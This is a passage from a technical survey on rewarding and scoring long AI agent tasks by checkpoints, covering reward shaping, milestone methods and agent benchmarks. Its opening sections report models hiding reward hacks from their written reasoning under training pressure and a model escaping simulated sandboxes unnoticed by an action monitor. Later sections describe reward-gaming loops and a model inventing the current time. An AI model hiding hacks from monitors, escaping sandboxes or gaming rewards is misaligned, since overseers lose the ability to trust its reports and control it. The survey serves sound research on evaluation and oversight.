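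Rewarding the written reasoning can make it less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, about a small experimental training run in which the reward put pressure on the model's reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (solutions that earn the reward without doing the task properly) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

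The kind of reward matters, however. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without anyone labelling that reasoning as good or bad. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case through training against a monitor, and it improved all three. Some of the damage may therefore be repairable, although a model whose written reasoning is more informative can still solve problems without it.

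Reading the agent's actions instead avoids the problem of unwritten reasoning, but AISI found that this kind of monitoring has weaknesses too. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

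AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Checkpoints depend much less than monitoring does on what a model writes. For example, comparing the old and new databases gives the same result whether the agent explained every command or none.

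## Rewarding checkpoints during training

An agent rewarded only at the end of a task learns nothing until one of its runs succeeds. Suppose an untrained database agent has a 40% chance of getting from each checkpoint to the next. It will start the new database in 40% of its runs but finish the migration in only about 1%. If the developer also rewards the earlier checkpoints, the agent can start learning much sooner. The difficulty is doing this without teaching the agent to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the task.

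Language-model agents usually face this problem because their rewards are typically zero at every step except the last, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Many developers train such agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the same task several times and scores each run by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If each run has a 1% chance of success, all eight runs in a group will fail 92% of the time. Every run's reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group.

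### When extra rewards speed up learning

Zhai and colleagues measure the benefit by counting rounds of value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates each state's value from those of neighboring states. All values start at zero, and each round carries information about a reward one step further back. In one example, the goal is eight steps from the start, so a reward at the goal alone takes eight rounds to influence the first move. With rewards at two states along the way, three rounds are enough, because no stretch between rewards is longer than three steps.

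Rewarding checkpoints provably works whenever actions have predictable results and every route passes through the same rewarded states once each, in the same order. The number of rounds falls from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest stretch, and the agent still takes the shortest path.

If some routes to the goal avoid the rewarded checkpoints, the agent may learn faster but take a longer path. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10 and is six steps away. A checkpoint lies two steps away in another direction, and from there the goal is eight steps further. With a discount of 0.9, the direct route is worth 5.9. If the checkpoint gives a reward of 5, the detour is worth 8.4, so the agent takes it. If the checkpoint gives only 1, the detour is worth 4.8 and the agent goes straight to the goal.

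Zhai and colleagues also trained an agent to play a small version of Pacman, in which it must eat every food pellet without being caught by a ghost. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The table gives the share of games won after different amounts of training.

| Extra reward | 500 games | 1,000 games | 2,500 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
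| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding pellets mostly saved training time, since the agent with no extra reward nearly caught up. Rewarding survival did lasting harm to the agent's performance. An agent can eat each pellet only once but can earn the survival reward at every step, so the agent rewarded for survival concentrated on dodging the ghost until the ghost caught it.

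### Rewards an agent can collect repeatedly

Rewarding checkpoints causes the same problem if an agent can leave a checkpoint and return to it. Suppose the database agent earns a reward of 1 each time the copied records match the originals again (M) and 10 for finishing the migration. It can corrupt a record and repair it in four steps. With 100 steps left, it would earn 25 by repeating this loop, more than the 10 it would earn by finishing.

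The loop is the better choice whenever more than 40 steps remain. If finishing takes four steps, an agent that knows its time limit can earn even more, 34, by looping for 96 steps and then finishing. With no time limit and no discount, an agent never has a reason to finish.

Making the reward smaller only delays the problem. At 0.1 per visit, the agent earns 2.5 from the loop in 100 steps but 50 in 2,000. Discounting limits the total, but not always by enough. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the agent gets 10 for reaching the goal and 100 each time it enters a checkpoint, which it can re-enter at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the checkpoint is worth a total of 1,000, so the agent never leaves.

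The best-known real case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

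### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999, known as potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that represents progress. At every step, the agent receives its normal reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state it moves to and γ is the discount. The agent gains when it makes progress and loses when it undoes it. Over a run of n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

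[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

When the discounted shaping rewards are summed over a run, everything cancels except γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential Φ to zero at the end of every run, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

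In the database loop, let Φ be 1 where M holds and 0 elsewhere, with no discount.

| Step | M afterwards | Reward for each arrival at M | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a copied record | False | 0 | −1 |
| Run the comparison | False | 0 | 0 |
| Change the record back | True | +1 | +1 |
| Run the comparison | True | 0 | 0 |
| Whole loop | | +1 | 0 |

The agent now earns nothing from looping. With a discount of 0.99, each loop lowers its return by about 0.04, because the same potential is discounted to 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, by the time the agent gets back to its starting state four steps later.

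The cancellation works for any potential that depends only on the state, even a badly chosen one. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the learner's first guess at the values. A bad guess slows learning but doesn't change what the agent would eventually learn. In practice, developers stop training long before an agent finds the best policy, so a bad guess can still leave it with a worse policy.

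Designers can easily lose the guarantee by letting the agent keep its potential when the run ends. Suppose that once M holds, the agent can either stop safely or try a switch that succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise ruins the copy. If the potential drops to zero at the end, stopping is worth 0 and trying is worth 0.5. If the agent keeps the potential, stopping is worth 1 and trying is worth 0.55, so stopping becomes the better choice.

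Shaping also can't enforce a mandated checkpoint such as the approval (A). If the final reward is the same with or without approval, the best policy may skip it, and including A in the potential doesn't change which policy is best. A developer who wants the agent to obtain approval has to make the final reward depend on it.

A simpler remedy is to reward each checkpoint only the first time the agent reaches it, which requires a memory such as a reward machine. This also means the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop, but it keeps its reward for M even if it later ruins the copy. Keeping the reward is sometimes better. For example, an agent that copies the records through an export file should delete the file afterwards, and a potential based on the file's existence would penalize the deletion. One-time rewards can still lead an agent to take a longer route, as in the detour example.

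### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest score

A developer who scores every step, as in process supervision, also has to decide how to combine the scores. The table compares three ways to do this when each score is between 0 and 1.

| Run | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps at 0.99 | 99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 99 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 | 98.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

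If the reward is the sum of the step scores, an agent can raise it by adding harmless steps, and a single disastrous step hardly matters. Multiplying the scores penalizes long runs, as it did in Lightman and colleagues' scoring, so an agent might leave out useful checks. The lowest score doesn't depend on length, but if it is the reward, the agent gets no credit for improving any step except the worst one.

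The same choice between adding and multiplying scores arises with checkpoints. An agent that reaches every checkpoint except the approval gets four fifths of the available reward if the scores are added and nothing if they are multiplied. Adding suits conditions that measure progress, while multiplying suits conditions that the agent must never skip.

Potential-based shaping uses a sum but avoids the problem with padding, because harmless extra steps don't change the potential. Jia and colleagues' result about advantages holds for the same reason, since an advantage is a difference in potential when the potential is the chance of success.

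### Comparing runs that reached the same milestone

Several recent methods apply these ideas to language-model agents. BEACON, from *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every action in a run the same score. If the agent does the first half of a task well and then fails, GRPO penalizes the good actions along with the bad ones. BEACON works as follows:

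1. The agent attempts the same task eight times.
2. A detector marks each moment when a run reaches a milestone, such as picking up an object, and a program cuts the run into segments at these points.
3. Each action in a segment that ends in a milestone earns a reward. The final action earns the full amount, and each earlier one earns 5% less than the one after it. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.
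4. The program compares each action's reward with the average reward per action in the same segment of all the runs that reached that milestone.
5. It adds the difference to the run's GRPO score, so the final result still counts.

The main test was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent performs by typing commands. On long tasks, where the best solution takes more than seven actions, a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) completed 92.9% when trained with BEACON and 53.5% when trained with GRPO.

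This gap probably overstates the benefit. The figures for long tasks are identical to those for a single type of task, finding two objects, and come from one random seed. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes another research group's results for the same type of task, in which GRPO reached 71.4% and GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same state, reached 93.7%. The BEACON paper reports 79.5% for GiGPO.

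Tests with parts of BEACON removed or degraded are more informative because the rest of the training stayed the same. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Version | ALFWorld, all tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Detector misses half the milestones | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Runs cut at random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| No score for the whole run | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |

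Cutting runs at random points was barely better than GRPO, so most of the benefit comes from putting the cuts at real milestones. Removing the score for the whole run badly hurt performance on ALFWorld, because the agent learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later.

BEACON is vulnerable to this because it assumes that what happens after a milestone depends only on the milestone state, not on how the agent got there. According to the paper, this is only approximately true when, for example, the agent has limited supplies or time. Suppose the database agent starts the new database by overwriting the only backup. Its actions up to N earn as much as those of a careful agent, or more if it was quicker. Only the score for the whole run penalizes those actions, and it penalizes every action in the run equally.

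The detector also has to ignore repeated checkpoints. Otherwise an agent could put an object down and pick it up again to create a new two-action segment. The actions in that segment would earn 0.98 on average, compared with 0.80 in a ten-action segment, so the repetition would look like efficient work.

MileGPO extracts its milestones from recorded runs. It builds on GraphGPO, which merges the runs into a map and rewards each action according to how close it brings the agent to success. Qian and colleagues report that MileGPO scored 94.6% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO, and 78.6% on WebShop, compared with 74.8%. The WebShop gain is doubtful because GraphGPO's developers had reported 78.7% for their own method.

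Giving every discovered milestone the same weight produced 89.7% and 73.8%, slightly worse than GraphGPO without milestones. The improvement appeared only when the program gave more weight to milestones with better evidence. Rewarding states just because successful runs passed through them can evidently reduce performance.

MileGPO rewards moves toward a milestone but ignores moves away from it, so an agent could earn the same reward again by going back and forth. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. They also penalize moves toward "traps", states that only failed runs visit. This discourages some loops, but not those through states that successful runs also visit.

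### Rewarding measured progress

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses potential differences to train agents that fix software bugs. The main part of the potential is a test score, which equals the share of initially failing tests that now pass, minus half the share of previously passing tests that now fail, minus a further 0.1 if any previously passing test now fails.

For example, suppose a fix must make four failing tests pass without breaking 200 others. An edit that fixes two tests and breaks ten raises the test score from 0 to 0.375, which is 0.5 for the fixes minus 0.1 and 0.025 for the broken tests. SWE-MILE multiplies the change by 0.2, so the edit earns 0.075, and repairing the ten broken tests later earns another 0.025. The agent also earns up to 0.05 for finding the relevant files, but nothing for opening the same file again. To avoid delays, a second copy of the environment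 repeats each edit and runs the tests while the agent keeps working. This added about two seconds to runs that typically took more than five minutes.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, the trained model succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for GRPO. It took 82 turns on average, compared with 114 for GRPO. Without the milestone rewards, its success rate fell to 59.4%. The gains may not carry over to the best current models, which are much stronger than this one. Claude Opus 5, for example, scores 96.0%.

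A version for writing whole programs is easier to exploit. It rewards the change in the number of passing tests, but counts at most three new passes or six new failures per step. An edit that makes 12 tests pass therefore earns 0.3, while four edits that each make three tests pass earn 1.2 in total. This encourages the agent to split its work into small edits.

The limits also stop the potential differences from canceling. Breaking 12 tests in one edit gives a reward of −0.6, and repairing them three at a time gives a total of 1.2, so an agent gains 0.6 by doing both. However, Cui and colleagues score each action mainly by its immediate effect and add only a fifth of the discounted later rewards. The edit that breaks the tests therefore still scores about −0.4, so training discourages it.

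Websites rarely come with tests, so *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses language models to measure progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals and judges when an agent has reached them. A second model learns to estimate progress from 0 to 1, using successful runs in which progress rises steadily from one subgoal to the next. The web agent's extra reward is proportional to the change in this estimate. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 43.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, which take place on realistic websites, compared with about 35% when trained without the progress estimate.

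The subgoals are only a rough guide to success. About 40% of successful runs skipped at least one subgoal, and 21% of the runs that reached every subgoal failed anyway. After training, the agent got stuck less often but more often stopped with a wrong answer, which happened in about 31% of runs. The paper attributes this partly to the model that judges success in training, which often checks that the agent ended on the right page without checking its answer, so an agent can earn the final reward with a wrong answer.

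The progress reward also leaves out the discount factor γ that appears in the shaping formula. If γ is below 1, this adds a small reward at every step, proportional to (1 − γ) times the estimated progress, which gives the agent a slight incentive to stay in states that look close to success. The paper acknowledges that practical methods like this one give up the strict guarantee.

### Searching from saved snapshots

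Milestones can also help an agent learn even when reaching them earns no reward. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, uses them to find solutions to computer tasks that its agents can't complete in a single attempt. These solutions then serve as training demonstrations.

1. A planning agent reads the task and the code of its final test, then proposes milestones and a check for each.
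2. Other agents attempt the first milestone. When one passes the check, the system saves a snapshot of the computer along with the agent's record of what it has done.
3. New attempts at the next milestone start from this snapshot. If they fail, the snapshot remains available for further attempts.
4. After the last milestone, the original test checks the whole result. The system keeps the complete path as a demonstration only if it passes.

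Starting from snapshots can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. If a task has three stages and the agent succeeds at each stage 10% of the time, it needs about 1,000 runs from the beginning to complete the task once, compared with about 30 single-stage attempts when it starts from snapshots.

In one case, agents built a 3D model of a greenhouse café. Three attempts at finishing the model started from the same snapshot, which already had the complete structure and equipment. One left the glass opaque and failed the final test, while the other two passed.

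The agent earns no reward for milestones, so it gains nothing by looping through them. NorthCUA's later reinforcement learning also rewards only the final result. The weakness is in how the system chooses demonstrations. When no attempt finishes a task, it keeps the parts that passed their milestone checks. The original test never examines these parts, so if a check is faulty, the model learns to imitate whatever passed it.

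Even a complete demonstration may be misleading because it leaves out the failed attempts from each snapshot, so a risky action that worked once in ten tries looks the same as one that always works. For example, the database agent might skip the final comparison of the records before the switch, and the demonstration might show the one attempt in which no customer happened to edit anything.

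## Scoring long tasks by checkpoints passed

A pass-or-fail test of a long task treats all unfinished runs alike, a weakness it shares with rewards given only at the end. Many test suites therefore give partial credit for the checkpoints an agent passed. How informative this score is depends on when the checker runs, how much each checkpoint counts and how often the checker is wrong.

### Matching a run to a graph of milestones

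Apple's ToolSandbox scores a run on what happened along the way. Lu and colleagues save a snapshot of the databases and the conversation after every turn. Each milestone comes with a similarity function, which compares it with a snapshot and returns a number from 0 to 1. The best match between milestones and turns is the one with the highest average similarity, so with m milestones the score is

score = max (1/m) × Σ sim(milestone, paired turn),

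where the maximum is over all pairings that respect the order in the graph.

In the text-message task, the assistant must turn on the phone's cellular service and look up the contact, in either order, before it calls the tool that sends messages.

| Turn | What happens | Milestone paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant looks up the contact | Contact looked up |
| 2 | It tries to send the message and gets a connection error | None |
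| 3 | It turns on cellular service | Service on |
| 4 | It sends the message again | Sending tool called |
| 5 | The message appears in the database | Right message stored |

The failed attempt in turn 2 does not lower the score. The program cannot pair it with the checkpoint "sending tool called", because the service was still off, so it pairs turn 4 with that checkpoint instead. A test that compared the run with a script, action by action, would have counted the attempt as an error. ToolSandbox measures efficiency separately, by counting turns.

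Within a milestone, the program combines the parts with a geometric mean. The phone number in the stored message must match exactly, while the text only has to be similar. With the right number and a text score of 0.81, the milestone scores √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. A wrong number reduces the milestone's score to 0, however good the text is. The program then takes the arithmetic mean of the milestone scores. An assistant that texts the wrong person therefore still earns 0.5 for turning on the service and looking up the contact, the same as one that stops before sending anything.

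The author can separate these two runs by adding the minefield "a message has gone to any other number". The assistant that texted the wrong person then gets 0, and the other keeps its 0.5.

Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields for tasks they made impossible by withholding a necessary tool. In one of these, the assistant cannot find out the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates time differences. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0. But when a task has only minefields, an assistant can score well by doing nothing. In the 2024 results, the small model Mistral-7B averaged 76.8 out of 100 on the impossible tasks, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o, because it often failed to call tools at all. Over all tasks, Mistral-7B averaged 29.8 and GPT-4o 73.0.

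Graphs like these take a lot of work to build. One expert wrote each task and its milestones, a second acted as the assistant and tried to complete it, and several rounds of tests with models followed. Lu and colleagues say this effort makes it harder to add more tasks.

### Checking during the run or at the end

Many test suites for long tasks check only the final state. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The checker tests all of them against the final state and ignores the order in which they were met, so that any valid route can earn full credit.

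However, the checker also gives full credit to some invalid routes. The database run N, B, M, S, A gets full marks because all five conditions are true at the end. A final-state check could detect the early switch only if it compared the times in the ticket system and the traffic log.

A final-state check also misses work that the agent did and then undid. If the agent reaches N, B and M and then corrupts a copied record, the check counts only N and B. That result is correct for someone who wants to know what remains to be done, since the records no longer match, but not for a developer who wants to know whether the agent can copy records correctly.

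### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, tested 17 models on 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They include repairing a program that analyses climate data, reproducing a published experiment and debugging a processor design. Each agent had 90 minutes. When the run ended, a grading program gave each of the task's K subtasks a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and the score for the task was

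R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ.

The weights wₖ are equal unless the author gives the final goal more weight. Some subtasks are scored yes or no, such as whether a service responds at the right address, and others are graded, such as how close a reproduced result is to the original. If three subtasks have weights of 1, 1 and 2 and the agent scores 1, 0.6 and 0 on them, the weighted average R is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4.

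A run passed if R was at least 0.95. The 782 runs, one for each model on each task, divided as follows.

| Score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

The middle group is the reason to give partial credit, since a pass-or-fail test would treat it like the bottom group. But many of its runs achieved little, and only 223 of the 782 runs scored 0.5 or more. Because grading happens at the end, the scores also do not prove that the agent completed the subtasks in a particular order or by a particular route. The exceptions are several game tasks, where the grader replays the agent's recorded moves in a fresh copy of the game to confirm that they lead to the result.

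Partial credit also separates models that would otherwise tie. If a pass had required a perfect score, ten of the 17 models would have passed nothing. The rank correlation between models' pass rates and their mean scores was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The two measures therefore rank the models similarly, but not closely enough to use one in place of the other.

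Some of the small differences in score may be due to chance. Among the models that passed exactly one task, mean scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, the mean difference over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 is weak evidence that one model is better.

The scores are more useful for finding out why runs failed. About 79% of unsuccessful runs were still going when time ran out, and their mean score was 0.35 or less for every model. In 14 others, the agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75, apparently treating the task as finished. More time might help the agents that timed out, but those that stopped early need to check their work better. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, likewise found that similar final results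 can come from different bottlenecks.

Newer models do better, though on a different version of the test. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repaired faults in the original tasks, added 31 new ones and doubled the time limit to three hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 37 of the 77 tasks, with a mean score of 0.69, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32, with a mean of 0.67. Much of this success came on 30 new tasks in which the agent sees examples of a program's output and must write a program that behaves the same way. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of these but only 13 of the other 47.

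GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of 46 tasks in the original test and 14 of 47 in the nearly identical part of the new version. Since the model was the same, changes to the test must explain most of the difference. Comparing a new model's score on the new version with an old model's score on the original would therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

The new version also grades each run every 30 minutes, which shows changes that a single check at the end would miss. The mean score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end, but 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where one bad move can ruin a good position.

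### Partial credit and finished tasks

Partial credit tends to understate how much models differ in finishing tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and the weakest of the six models, GLM-5.3-Flash, passed 74%. At these rates, the models would finish 0.88⁶ = 46% and 0.74⁶ = 16% of six-segment runs, very close to the measured 47% and 16%. If every run ended at its first failed segment, the models would pass an average of 65% and 40% of the six segments, so a nearly threefold difference in finished runs would appear as a less than twofold difference in partial credit.

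The two measures can rank models differently. These are OSWorld 2.0 results for three models that were current in mid-2026, at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed far fewer tasks. A company that needs finished expense claims would choose the wrong model if it looked only at partial credit.

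### Early warning of dangerous abilities

Testers also count checkpoints to assess whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) breaks each of its security challenges into yes-or-no checkpoints taken from a published solution, such as identifying a service, recovering login details or gaining first access to a machine. A checker reads the record of the run and counts how many the agent passed. The checkpoints describe results, so the agent can use any tool that achieves them.

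Counting the steps an agent completes can be more informative than recording only whether it finished the task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AISI, describes The Last Ones, a simulated network on which agents practise a long attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Below that budget, a pass-or-fail test gives every model zero, including one that would have finished with more tokens. A count of completed steps would show which models were close to finishing.

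A false zero is a more serious mistake here than an inflated partial score, because developers and governments may rely on the score when deciding which safeguards a model needs. But attack steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes half of them may still be far from completing the attack. The number of checkpoints passed also depends on the token budget. On shorter security tasks, AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, has an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length at that success rate rose to about four hours.

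### How often honest checkers are wrong

Checkers can produce wrong results even when no agent is trying to cheat. The most exact method compares the state with a stated condition, such as "cellular service is on", and most of its errors come from poorly written conditions. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A checker that looks only at the places along the route will accept a driving route. A condition can also be too strict and reject a correct answer over a harmless formatting difference. To find both kinds of fault, OSWorld 2.0's designers had two people complete each task, ran several agents on it and studied what the checker accepted.

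When the result is a program, a checker can test it on cases the agent never sees. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, these hidden cases account for most of the score. They use renamed fields, missing values and other variations, so an agent cannot score well by writing code that handles only the visible examples.

Hidden tests can have bugs, and so can the tasks they belong to. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two versions of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks. After its maintainers revised one programming task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%, so most of the earlier failures were weak evidence of the agents' ability. On another task, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% because the checker had been accepting wrong answers. A faulty installation had left it without the correct one.

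For conversations and written documents, the checker is often a language model. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to test customer-service agents at the payment company PayPal. Building a full copy of the company's databases would have been expensive, so one model infers what they would contain from the conversation and the tool calls. A second model, the judge, compares this inferred state with the expected one and decides whether the agent achieved the customer's goal.

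The paper's summary gives the agreement between people and the judge as over 90%. But on the most important question, whether the agent had achieved the goal, agreement among two experts and the judge was 82.7%. It was 94.7% on whether the simulated customer or tools had made up facts. Because the sample was only 50 conversations, the true figure for goals could easily be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The two experts may also have disagreed with each other in some cases, which would mean the goals were ambiguous. The inferred state was correct in 92% of 50 sampled cases.

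When Chuang and colleagues switched the judge to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rates of all five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. A language-model judge therefore seems more reliable for ranking agents than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

Asking a model the same question several times is a poor substitute for checking its answer. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each of a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks ten times. When all ten attempts gave the same value, it was still wrong 34% of the time. Giving the model tools and instructions for testing its claims against the source files worked better, raising the average score across five sets of tasks by 6.4 points over a single attempt.

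Even a correct pass may not show that the agent can do the task reliably. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench. In 68 of them, the agent's score moved to a different band over five runs of the same task.

Random checker errors affect a strict pass rate much more than partial credit. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, and the checker wrongly fails good work 1% of the time, independently for each checkpoint. A perfect run then loses 1% of its partial credit on average, but has a 24% chance of failing at least one checkpoint and being counted as a failure. Partial credit is therefore worth reporting even when only finished tasks matter, because it helps identify runs that failed a single check out of 27 and should be reviewed.

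### Arbitrary weights and unfinished work

Two objections to partial credit are that the weights are arbitrary and that completing 90% of a task may be worth nothing. In the database example, the weights can decide which of two agents scores higher. One agent reaches N, B, M and A but stops before the switch (S). The other reaches N, M and S but skips the backup test (B) and the approval (A).

| Scoring rule | Stops before the switch | Skips the test and the approval |
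|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| S counts four times as much as the others | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Half the credit held back until the task is complete | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights, with a minefield for an unapproved switch | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 |

Moving the traffic is the purpose of the task, which is a reason to count S more heavily, but doing so ranks the agent that broke the company's rule above the one that followed it. A minefield or a similar hard limit handles mandated checkpoints better than any choice of weights.

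TheAgentCompany, a test suite that simulates a small software company, reserves half of each task's score for finishing it, because a finished task has extra value. An agent's score is half the share of points it earned, plus 0.5 if it earned them all, so an agent with 90% of the points gets 0.45 instead of 0.90. But the rule halves the score of every unfinished run, so their ranking still depends on how many points each checkpoint is worth. ToolSandbox has no bonus for finishing.

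If one run passes every checkpoint that another passes and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. This is always true when the checkpoints form a single chain and the two runs stop at different points, as in the security challenges. When the order is free, as with B, M and A, the ranking often depends on the weights. A tester can avoid much of this problem by publishing which checkpoints each run passed, so that readers can apply their own weights.

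The other objection applies to every scoring rule, because the value of unfinished work depends on what someone can do with it. If the database agent stops after N, B and M, an employee can get the approval and make the switch in a few minutes. If it stops after copying 90% of the records and leaves no list of the missing ones, the employee may have to start again.

This question matters because failed runs are expensive. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra used about $101 of computing at list prices on each task it passed and $664 on each one it failed. Depending on the model, 83% to 99% of spending went to tasks the model never passed. A company that can use only finished work should treat that money as lost and judge agents by their pass rates. But if its staff can take over unfinished work, it needs to know which checkpoints still hold when the agent stops and how hard the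 remaining ones are.

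## Estimating whole-task success from tests started at checkpoints

Partial credit shows how far an agent got but not how often it would finish, and measuring the completion rate directly can take a very large number of runs. An agent that completes a task once in 400 attempts will probably fail every run in a test of 100. Testers can instead start the agent at each checkpoint, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates, which takes far fewer runs. However, the estimate is too low if agents can finish by routes that avoid the checkpoints, and too high if the prepared starting states are better than the ones agents reach on their own.

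### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate how likely a model was to complete dangerous tasks, such as setting up its own servers, when complete successes were rare. The method works as follows:

1. An author divides the task into milestones that must come true in a fixed order.
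2. For each milestone, testers prepare an environment where all the earlier ones already hold.
3. They run the agent from there several times and record how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. They multiply the pass rates.

For a task with n milestones, the estimate is

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone from a state where the first one holds.

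Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each 1 time in 20, so it completes the whole task 1 time in 400. In 100 runs of the whole task, only about five get past the first stage, so testers learn almost nothing about the second. Running each stage separately 100 times gives them equally good information about both.

| | 100 complete runs | 100 runs of each stage |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.25% | 0.25% |
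| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.50 points | 0.16 points |
| Chance that the estimate is zero | 78% | 1% |

The milestone method's variance is about 9.6 times lower than that of 100 complete runs. But the milestone method uses 200 stage attempts, while 100 complete runs use only about 105 if each run stops as soon as it fails. Compared with 190 complete runs, which would use about as many stage attempts as the milestone method, its variance is still about five times lower.

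*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that dividing a task this way never increases the variance of the estimate. The proof assumes that every stage gets as many runs as the whole task would have had, and that the stage rates multiply to the true rate. The paper also notes that reliability engineers use a similar method, subset simulation, to estimate the chance of rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related technique to language models. Both techniques start each stage from samples that got through the previous one, whereas Phuong and colleagues started from a solution written by a person.

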